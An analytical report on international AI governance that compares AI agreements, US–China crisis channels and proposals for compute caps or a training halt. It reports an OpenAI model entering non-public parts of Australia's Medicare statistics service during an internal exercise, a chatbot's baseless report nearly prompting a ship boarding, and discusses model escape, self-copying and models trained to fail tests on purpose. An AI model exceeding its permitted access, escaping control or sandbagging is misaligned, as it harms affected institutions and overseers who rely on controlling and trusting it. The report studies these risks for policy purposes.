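An agreement can be high on one scale and low on another. The Limited Test Ban Treaty is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 agreement between the Western and Soviet blocs, was moderately precise but explicitly non-binding. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three scales.

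A rule can score high and still require little. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A precise limit of 55 would not slow them down, but a vague instruction to drive slowly might. Similarly, a compute cap set above anything companies planned to build would not constrain them. Vagueness does more damage in international agreements than in domestic law, though, because there is rarely a court to define "slowly", so each government interprets the rule for itself.

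Scoring four AI instruments on these scales takes some judgement:

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Low | Low | Low |
| UK–US memorandum on AI safety, 2024 | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 2026 | Low | Low to moderate | Low |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention, 2024 | High once in force, with large exemptions | Low | Low |

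In the Bletchley Declaration, governments recognised that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm and resolved to cooperate on identifying the risks. None of them promised to test a particular model or to stop any activity. The declaration was still useful because both the United States and China signed its description of the danger.

The British and American governments signed a memorandum in April 2024 that committed their AI safety institutes to develop common testing methods and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. Outsiders can check whether the joint test took place. Later that year, the institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The memorandum delegates little authority because both institutes belong to the governments that signed it, and no third party oversees them.

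The text of the Paris Call in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) mixes firm and weak promises. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers commit to having mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. But they promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On incident reporting, the signatories recognise the value of stronger arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text contains no deadlines, and nobody is responsible for judging whether the signatories have kept their promises.

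*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacked enforcement power. Stanciuc also points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. Sources disagree about who signed. The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies, while Stanciuc lists six governments and ten companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom appear only on the Dutch list. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but the United States, which regulates them, did not, although Bessent took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

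### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Parties must make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention is the only one of the four instruments designed to be legally binding, but it leaves out much of what governments discuss about frontier AI.

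Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law and the country's democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because of that testing exception, the convention might cover an experimental model that escaped from a laboratory and broke into a hospital's computers, but a government could dispute this.

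Governments can also choose whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. Each party reports on its actions within two years and periodically after that, and sets up its own independent oversight. If two parties disagree about what the convention means, they have to settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means, with no court to make a final decision.

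The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, according to the Dutch treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. That ratification was the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until April 2027.

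Some descriptions make the convention sound further along than it is. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) refers to obligations on 44 signatory states as of December 2025. That number seems to come from counting the EU's 27 members separately and adding the 17 other countries that had signed by then. Signing also does not require a government to carry out the convention's main provisions. The United States signed in 2024 and has not ratified. China did not take part in the negotiations, so it could join only after the convention enters into force, by an invitation that every party agrees to.

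### Why American negotiators avoid treaties

The US Constitution lets the president make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent. When all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. In 2012 a UN convention on disability rights, which drew partly on American law, fell short of two-thirds with 61 votes in favor and 38 against.

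US presidents have relied on executive agreements, which account for more than nine in ten of the binding international agreements the United States has concluded since the Second World War. Executive agreements may not be enough for AI. A 1961 law requires either a treaty or an act of Congress for agreements that limit American armaments in a militarily significant way, and it is unclear whether a cap on training compute would count as such a limit. Congress would probably have to legislate in any case, because private companies own most of the compute and the president would need legal authority to enforce the cap on them.

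A political commitment needs no congressional vote, so an American negotiator who wants a result this year has a strong reason to prefer one. The other side has to consider how long the commitment will last. The Obama administration made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment. During the talks, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke the deal. President Trump withdrew from it in 2018.

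The two-thirds rule can also help a negotiator. A treaty that gets 67 votes has supporters in both parties and is more likely to survive a change of president. If Chinese officials doubted that an American promise on compute would outlast the administration that made it, Senate consent might be worth the delay. But a treaty that fails in the Senate could leave both governments worse off than a modest statement would have.

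### Whether non-binding pledges change behaviour

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to explain what level of risk the company would consider intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

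By March 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. None of the three Chinese signatories had. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before the pledge, and Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the summit, perhaps in preparation. The pledge could therefore explain at most nine or ten of the 12 frameworks. That is still a real effect for a pledge with no penalties, and some of those companies would probably not have written a framework without it.

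It is harder to tell whether the companies changed how they built or released their models. They set their own thresholds and can rewrite them. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without timely information about its safety testing. Google said it was honouring its commitments. The Seoul text scores low on delegation because it gave nobody the authority to decide who was right.

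In the early 1990s, scholars including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes observed that governments mostly keep their international agreements, even though they are rarely punished for breaking them. They blamed most violations on unclear wording, a lack of administrative capacity, or changed circumstances. To reduce violations, they recommended openness, technical help and better ways of settling disputes.

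Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that governments choose which agreements to make, and usually choose ones they can easily keep. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes, because it has switched to easier music. Someone who counted only the mistakes would conclude that rehearsals were useless. To judge a treaty, one has to know its depth as well as whether states comply with it. They defined depth as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

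One model illustrates the problem with two countries that each charge a 100% tariff on the other's goods. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5%, the threat of suspending the deal for two periods is enough to prevent cheating. With deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement, so the punishment has to last longer. Even if one violation would end cooperation forever, the deepest cut they could sustain is about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general result is that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

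A binding agreement can require little change from its parties. The EU, which has ratified the Council of Europe convention, declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, which was already law. It can therefore probably comply in full while changing very little. The Seoul commitments also meant little change for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already published frameworks, but more for a company that had none.

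One reply is that low compliance can also make an agreement look worse than it is. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, separates compliance from effectiveness, meaning how much an agreement changes behaviour. If one country promises to cut pollution by 50% and manages 30%, while another promises 5% and delivers it, only the second has complied, but the first has made a cut six times as large.

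Shallow agreements can also become deeper. The ozone agreements went from general duties in 1985 to a 50% cut in the main chemicals in 1987, and then to a complete phase-out. Something like this has happened with the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish them, and those that fail to could face a fine. The pledge probably made the law easier to write, because legislators could ask for something the leading companies already had.

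These replies do not fully answer Downs and colleagues. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so enforcement helped deepen cooperation on ozone. Their objection is weaker in an assurance game, where a public pledge can make each side more confident that the other will hold back, but a pledge would do much less in a prisoner's dilemma. The evidence from Seoul suggests that pledges can get companies to write down and publish their safety policies. It gives little reason to think that a pledge alone would stop a government or a company from building a system it expected to win the race.

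### Unofficial talks as preparation

In track-two talks, scientists and former officials can discuss ideas that a government isn't ready to propose. Participants speak for themselves, so a government can learn how the other side might react to an idea without committing itself.

The best-known precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed using sealed, automatic seismic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. Both sides took the proposal seriously, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev adopted the idea later that year. But it did not settle the two governments' political disagreement over how many on-site inspections to allow, and the 1963 test ban treaty left underground tests out.

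Pugwash may have had more influence on missile defence. In the 1960s, American participants argued to their Soviet colleagues that missile defences would make each side build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this argument when American leaders made it in 1967, but in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that limited such defences. Historians give the scientists some of the credit. The high cost of the defences and doubts about whether they would work also mattered, and these causes are hard to separate.

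The International Dialogues on AI Safety have had a similar role since October 2023, bringing together senior Chinese and Western scientists, such as the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed several red lines for AI. They said, for example, that no system should help people build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they called for international agreements on emergency preparedness and more research on verification.

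The participants include people with access to senior officials in both countries, and their statements give diplomats wording that Chinese and Western experts have already accepted. But agreement among scientists may be a poor guide to what their governments would accept. Many of the scientists are already worried about AI, and no participant would be held responsible for losing a military or commercial advantage. Chinese participants may also have less freedom to disagree with their government in public.

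Ebner and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts on AI governance, with a focus on Latin America. The respondents considered academics and civil-society groups the most trustworthy participants but thought these groups lacked the power to shape the results. Respondents thought the most promising areas for early cooperation were capacity-building, incident reporting and common categories of risk. All of these can start without a treaty, and none requires a government to reveal much about its most advanced models.

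### Matching goals to instruments

The choice of instrument should depend mainly on how much a party could gain by breaking its promise, how often the details will change, and whether private companies have to comply.

| Safety goal | Suitable instrument | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A common description of the dangers | Summit declaration or UN General Assembly resolution | Many countries can join, and few would gain much by breaking it |
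| Warnings about serious incidents | Joint statement, followed by a memorandum between the responsible agencies | Leaders can start it quickly, but a hotline needs staff and procedures |
| Comparable safety tests | Memorandum between AI institutes, followed by a technical standard | Methods change too often for a treaty |
| Published company safety frameworks | Voluntary commitments, followed by national laws | Pledges can establish the practice, and laws can reach companies that refuse |
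| Human control over nuclear launch decisions | Joint statement | Both sides already want it, and a treaty would add little without a way to check |
| A cap on training compute | Treaty, or an executive agreement that Congress approves | Each side could gain by cheating, and companies need a legal duty to obey |
| Limits that change as AI improves | Framework convention with protocols and a voting procedure for updates | Governments can revise the details without renegotiating everything |
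| Long-term access to chips or models in return for restraint | Treaty or other binding agreement | The recipient gives something up and needs to know that the supply will continue |

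## Crisis channels and technical exchange between the United States and China

A system for warning each other about serious incidents is the most practical thing the United States and China have agreed on in AI. It is a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting anyone's capabilities. Other examples are hotlines and advance notice of missile tests, which, unlike a cap on warheads, leave a country's arsenal intact.

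The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 shows how much a confidence-building measure can do. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and some had collided. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, to stop aiming guns and missile launchers at each other in mock attacks, and to give three to five days' notice of exercises that endangered shipping. Officers met every year to review complaints. Neither navy gave up any ships or weapons, but the rules did restrict what captains could do, so the distinction between confidence-building measures and limits isn't perfectly clear.

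Like public pledges, crisis channels and technical exchange help most in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would still gain by racing even if it understood the other perfectly.

### The talks from 2024 to 2026

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their officials should discuss AI, and the officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. Each side issued its own statement. No second round followed while Biden was in office.

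In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This limit on the use of AI was probably easy to accept, since neither military was known to want a machine to make that decision. It also left a lot of room for AI to influence the decision. For example, an officer who has a few minutes to act on an AI system's warning of an attack is still formally in control.

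Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, on the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that he and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue there but did not formalise it.

Bessent met He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and told reporters afterwards that the dialogue now existed. He also said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

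It accepted within the week. After Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced, in separate texts, a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight items. It also says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

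Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent described their understanding on military decisions.

### Comparing the two sides' accounts

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Concern about misuse of AI, including by China | Objection to American restrictions; the UN should be the main channel for AI governance |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
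| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and an incident channel | An "AI" dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: humans should be involved in military decisions | AI should always remain under human control; no specific military rule |

The September texts match closely, except in what they call the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is probably harmless, though a memorandum on incidents would need a single definition.

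The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". Sputnik reported that China's foreign ministry, when asked whether the new mechanism mainly reflected American thinking, said that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to Washington.

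The accounts of Shenzhen differ more. In Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump*, the official Chinese account, Xi calls for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump calls for cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Neither mentions military decisions. Xi's general statement is consistent with what Bessent described but doesn't confirm it.

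Bessent's wording also varied within a single interview. Lawder and Chiacu quote him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and finally that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved". A ship's defences that automatically shoot down incoming missiles would violate the broadest version but comply with the narrowest. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

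Some reports went further and said the two governments had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. That phrase does not appear in the Chinese account or in Bessent's quoted remarks. Lawder and Chiacu mention "other safeguards" in paraphrase but don't name any. The guardrails are best treated as unconfirmed until one of the governments publishes a text.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. A week later, the governments had announced no separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, after the leaders had gone home, the magazine Caixin published Abiri's column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) with a caption that still described the round as scheduled for that month. Officials may have held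 the round quietly in Shenzhen, but neither government seems to have published an account of it, and both would have had reason to announce a meeting that settled the channel's rules.

### What a working channel needs

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to install a direct cable link, which opened at the end of that August. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators tested the line around the clock.

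The Washington-Moscow hotline had its first serious use in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. An AI channel would serve a similar purpose, letting one side explain an event that the other could mistake for an attack.

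The closest model for accident reports is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in September 1986 after the Chernobyl accident. The reactor exploded early on 26 April, and the Soviet government made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Both the United States and China are parties to the convention.

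| | Hotline, 1963 | Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | US–China AI channel, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Any emergency, as leaders judge it | A release that could matter for radiation safety in another country | "Incidents", undefined |
| Staff | Operators on duty at all hours | A contact point in each country that is always available | Not announced |
| Content | Whatever the leaders write | Time, place, nature, likely cause and expected course of the accident | Not announced |
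| Deadline | None | "Forthwith", with updates | Bessent spoke of swift notice |
| Duty to answer | None | Prompt replies to requests for more information, as far as practicable | Not announced |

The hotline could work without a threshold because only the leaders used it, but an alert system that officials run needs one, or each official will wait for someone else to decide. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, says the main unsettled question is who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security, and whether one government can set the threshold alone. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that the November round should define a major risk and settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. It also called for consequences for a government that fails to report, which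 is more than American officials have asked for in public.

Staffing the channel may be difficult. The Treasury leads for the United States, but a Treasury duty officer who received a Chinese warning overnight would need someone on hand who could read server logs. CAISSI has very few people with those skills. According to Huxiu, China has not clearly said who would run its end. The planned military memorandum complicates matters further, because an accident with a military AI system could fall under either arrangement.

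A useful notice would say which model was involved, when the incident began, which systems the model reached, whether it was still running, and how to recognise its traffic. A company could provide all of this without handing over its weights or training methods. The convention's approach of a quick first notice followed by updates suits AI well, because the first account of an incident is often wrong.

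American officials have most reason to worry about whether China would honour the duty to answer. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In April 2001, when an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, the US ambassador spent hours trying to get a senior Chinese official on the phone. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

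Beijing has also closed channels in protest. It suspended several in 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, according to Axios' *Biden and China's Xi agree to resume military-to-military communications* (2023). When Biden and Xi restored the military talks, Biden said they had agreed to "pick up the phone, call one another, and we'll take the call". The two countries did not agree on contact between their regional commanders until August 2024, BenarNews' *US, China rebuild military-to-military contacts, as Beijing warns about Taiwan* reported.

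One explanation is that Chinese officials can't speak until the leadership has decided what to say. Another is that Beijing sees little reason to make American surveillance near its coast safer. A better phone line would fix neither problem. It might help to separate acknowledging a message from responding to it. A duty officer could then confirm within an hour that a warning had arrived and that engineers were looking at it, without saying who was at fault. Regular use would help too. *Before the first AI crisis: Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for such a habit in its title, and monthly test messages about minor incidents would be an easy way to form one.

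In 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that each government would give timely responses to the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, with a hotline for requests that stalled. China has therefore accepted something like a duty to answer before. The ministerial talks behind the arrangement lapsed after 2017 as relations worsened, which suggests that an AI channel should be able to keep operating if the talks around it stop.

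### Would the Medicare breach have qualified?

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. This happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes, and OpenAI found no evidence that individual records had been accessed. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident completely unacceptable.

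Suppose the portal had belonged to China's health insurance administration. Whether the United States would have had to warn China depends on the exact wording of the American proposal, and news reports differ on whether it covers incidents that could *threaten* national security or incidents that could *affect* it. An American official could conclude in good faith that a look at health statistics did not meet the first standard, but an American AI agent inside a Chinese government system would almost certainly meet the second.

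Yuyuan Tantian's examples are models that escape or get out of control. The breach would probably qualify, because the model went where it had no permission to go. But the two governments would first have to agree on what counts as losing control, and a company could argue that an agent that went too far in doing its assigned task was never out of control.

A threshold modelled on the nuclear convention would cover accidents that crossed a border, or might have, in a way that mattered to another country. An AI version might cover any case where a developer's model enters a foreign government's systems without permission. The breach would clearly qualify. This threshold seems the best choice for a first agreement, because applying it depends mostly on facts and no government has to judge the other's national security.

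The channel would carry more notices, but probably not too many. Huxiu cites a count by the British organisation CLTR of 306 cases of AI systems getting out of control in July 2026. If one in fifty of those had crossed between the United States and China, the channel would have carried about six notices that month.

Even a good threshold would not have been enough in June, because a government can only pass on what it knows, and the company knew first. California's law on frontier developers requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it counts loss of control only when it causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach would probably have fallen outside it. If OpenAI had waited three months to tell anyone, a 24-hour deadline between governments would have started three months late. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed,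 called private-sector involvement a key missing element. A US–China channel therefore needs a domestic rule requiring developers to report quickly to their own governments.

Without a warning, Chinese investigators would have found an intruder on a government server, traced it to an American company and had to guess whether an intelligence agency was behind it. Christopher LaRoche argues, according to an EconoTimes summary, that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and for responding, so one could misread a technical failure as an attack. A prompt notice would make this less likely but would not be conclusive, because a government caught spying could also claim that an AI agent had strayed beyond its task. Investigators would want logs they could compare with their own, and proof that the model had stopped.

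An AI system can cause a dangerous incident without escaping. Huxiu retells a CNN report that an American military analyst used an AI chatbot in the spring of 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off for a boarding operation before a senior analyst realised the intelligence was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. Huxiu suggests that the exposure of this case two days before the New York talks led to the incident channel, but neither government has made that connection.

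If CNN's account is right, the ship incident came closer to causing a confrontation than the Medicare breach would have. Washington would also be least likely to report this kind of case. The model stayed within the systems it was meant to run on, the Americans caught the error themselves, and telling Beijing would have meant admitting that they nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. An incident channel would have been more useful an hour later, if the boarding had gone ahead.

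### Which safety techniques rivals can share

Bessent also wants the dialogue to prevent some incidents. In his 10 November speech, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, The Straits Times reported. China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither topic, EconoTimes noted.

A country that teaches its rival to build safer AI may also be teaching it to build better AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers four dangers of joint work: it could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular to catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software. The paper concludes that the most suitable areas may be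 research on verification, meaning ways to check claims about AI systems, and shared protocols, such as agreed procedures for handling incidents.

Their approach is more useful than a general rule for or against cooperation, because safety techniques differ greatly in how risky they are to share. Agreeing on a list of incident types reveals almost nothing. Advice on isolating a model under test from the internet is also fairly safe to share, and American companies have some to offer after their difficult experience in the summer of 2026. Each side would benefit directly if the other's agents stayed inside their test environments.

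Sharing tests for dangerous capabilities requires more care. The two governments could agree on how to run a fair test, such as how many attempts to give the model and how to detect cheating. Sharing the questions would be riskier, because a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains information that could help someone make one, and a developer who has the questions can train a model to fail them on purpose. Sharing the scores would also reveal how advanced each side's models are.

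Methods for making a model follow instructions are the hardest to share safely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the higher-rated ones, began partly as safety research, then helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. An American official could reasonably refuse to share an unpublished successor to it with China.

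Governments faced a similar question with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, American engineers developed permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from being armed without a code from higher authority. American officials and scientists wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because a rogue Soviet officer was a danger to Americans, so they described the idea to their Soviet counterparts. They could explain it without revealing the design of a warhead, and the locks do not increase a weapon's range or explosive power.

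The precedent also shows the limits of such sharing. In the 1990s the United States considered similar help for China and decided against it. After 2001 it gave Pakistan equipment and training to secure its arsenal but held back the locks. By then the locks were integral to a weapon's design, so sharing them would have required both sides to reveal more about their weapons. AI safety techniques may follow the same course. The idea of an isolated test environment is easy to share, but sharing a monitoring system built around one company's model would reveal a lot about that model.

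A subtler objection is that a government that trusts its technology more may use it more, which matches what Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in their race model. A military with a reliable lock on its weapons can keep more of them ready to fire, and one that has learned to test its AI systems well may let them make more decisions. This weakens the case for sharing but does not defeat it, because most of the incidents so far have come from systems that their developers were already using.

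### Modest dialogue or negotiated constraints

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the two countries might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes, though he warns that distrust could get in the way. The case for starting small is that few other options are available, since Beijing objects to measures that would restrict its ability to catch up and Trump has been reluctant to add guardrails. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a notification mechanism requires the two sides only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. It needs no vote in Congress, and officials who have already met will be quicker to believe one another in a crisis.

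Others, including Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, think the talks should aim to constrain what the two countries build. The strongest argument for this view is that a warning arrives after something has gone wrong. If an advanced model escapes and copies itself to machines around the world, prompt notice may be of little use. A friendly dialogue can also take the place of harder bargaining, because both governments can point to it as progress while they carry on as before. Harjani expects little to change "in terms of actually dialling back competition".

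Both sides have some historical support. The hotline agreement of June 1963 came weeks before the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and the Incidents at Sea agreement was signed in the same week as the first treaty limits on American and Soviet nuclear forces. But the missile crisis had frightened both governments into wanting all of these agreements, so the modest ones may not have led to the ambitious ones. The American and Chinese militaries have had a consultation agreement on safety at sea since 1998 and added rules for encounters in 2014, but no arms limit has followed.

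Chan's approach is still the better place to start, because a cap on AI development would need an agreed definition of losing control of a model, and an incident channel would force the two governments to write one. Supporters of constraints should judge the channel by whether the governments do so. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A published definition of a reportable incident would be a small result, but it would give this dialogue its first standard that either government could be shown to have violated.

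## Limits on AI development that governments could accept

A limit is a state's promise not to do something it could otherwise do. A country without large data centres would give up little by promising not to train frontier models, while the United States and China would give up a great deal. Neither the United States nor China has made that promise.

### Five kinds of limit

| Limit | What the government promises | A clear breach | A case the parties could dispute |
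|---|---|---|---|
| On use | Never to let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon | A system that can launch without a human order | A system that picks the targets and leaves a human to approve the list |
| On behaviour or capability | Not to allow models that, for example, copy themselves without permission | A company keeps running a model after tests show that it does this | A model that does it only when a user tricks it |
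| Testing before release | Not to allow the release of a model that hasn't gone through agreed tests | A company sells an untested model | A company uses an untested model internally for months |
| Compute threshold | Not to allow a training run above a set number of FLOP | A run twice the permitted size | Two runs just under the limit, with the results merged |
| Halt to frontier training | Not to allow anyone to train more capable general-purpose models | A secret frontier training run | Research that makes small models more capable |

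American and Chinese leaders have so far accepted only limits on use, covering nuclear launch and, by Bessent's account, other military decisions. These limits are easy to accept because a government can comply with them and still build any model it likes. Because they don't restrict which models governments build, they do little about the risk that a model escapes during training.

Scientists in both the United States and China support limits on how AI systems behave. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* reports that leading scientists from both countries want to rule out power seeking, cyberattacks and deception, in addition to the red lines on weapons and self-copying proposed by the International Dialogues on AI Safety. A government that promised to prevent these behaviours could break its promise without knowing it, since developers often discover what a model can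 do only after they have trained it. In practice, the government would be promising to stop and repair a model once tests revealed such behaviour.

Testing before release is the strongest point of agreement among governments, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. That seems optimistic, because the American scheme is voluntary and one of the main Chinese examples is a laboratory's own framework. A rule about release would also not have covered the Medicare breach, which happened during OpenAI's internal training and testing.

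A compute threshold can either trigger extra scrutiny or forbid a training run. GCSP reports that South Korean rules and a Chinese standards framework both single out models trained with around $10^{26}$ FLOP, and that a draft American bill would use a comparable figure. All three thresholds trigger scrutiny. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that governments might ideally approve a safety case, a structured argument that a particular model is safe. The science of AI safety is too undeveloped for that, so researchers use training compute as a stand-in.

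### The case for a halt, premise by premise

The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains the full text of a treaty led by the United States and China. An earlier paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), contains a draft of a global moratorium.

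The MIRI draft bans training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and more than $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training on models that existed before the treaty. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no approval. The $10^{24}$ limit is a hundredth of the $10^{26}$ FLOP that some governments use to define the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, would have been illegal to train, but people could keep using it and other existing models.

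The chip rule applies to any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each government must bring all such clusters into declared facilities and hand over a register of their locations, types and quantities. It must then update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP but two years to reach $10^{24}$, so a cluster small enough to stay off the register would be poorly suited to training a banned model.

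The argument for all this has six premises:

1. Superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could well cause human extinction.
2. Nobody can tell beforehand which training run will produce a dangerous model.
3. Preventing a dangerous model is much easier than controlling one that exists.
4. A limit on compute fails unless it comes with a limit on research.
5. The halt has to cover every country that could build superintelligence.
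6. The risk is large enough to justify the costs.

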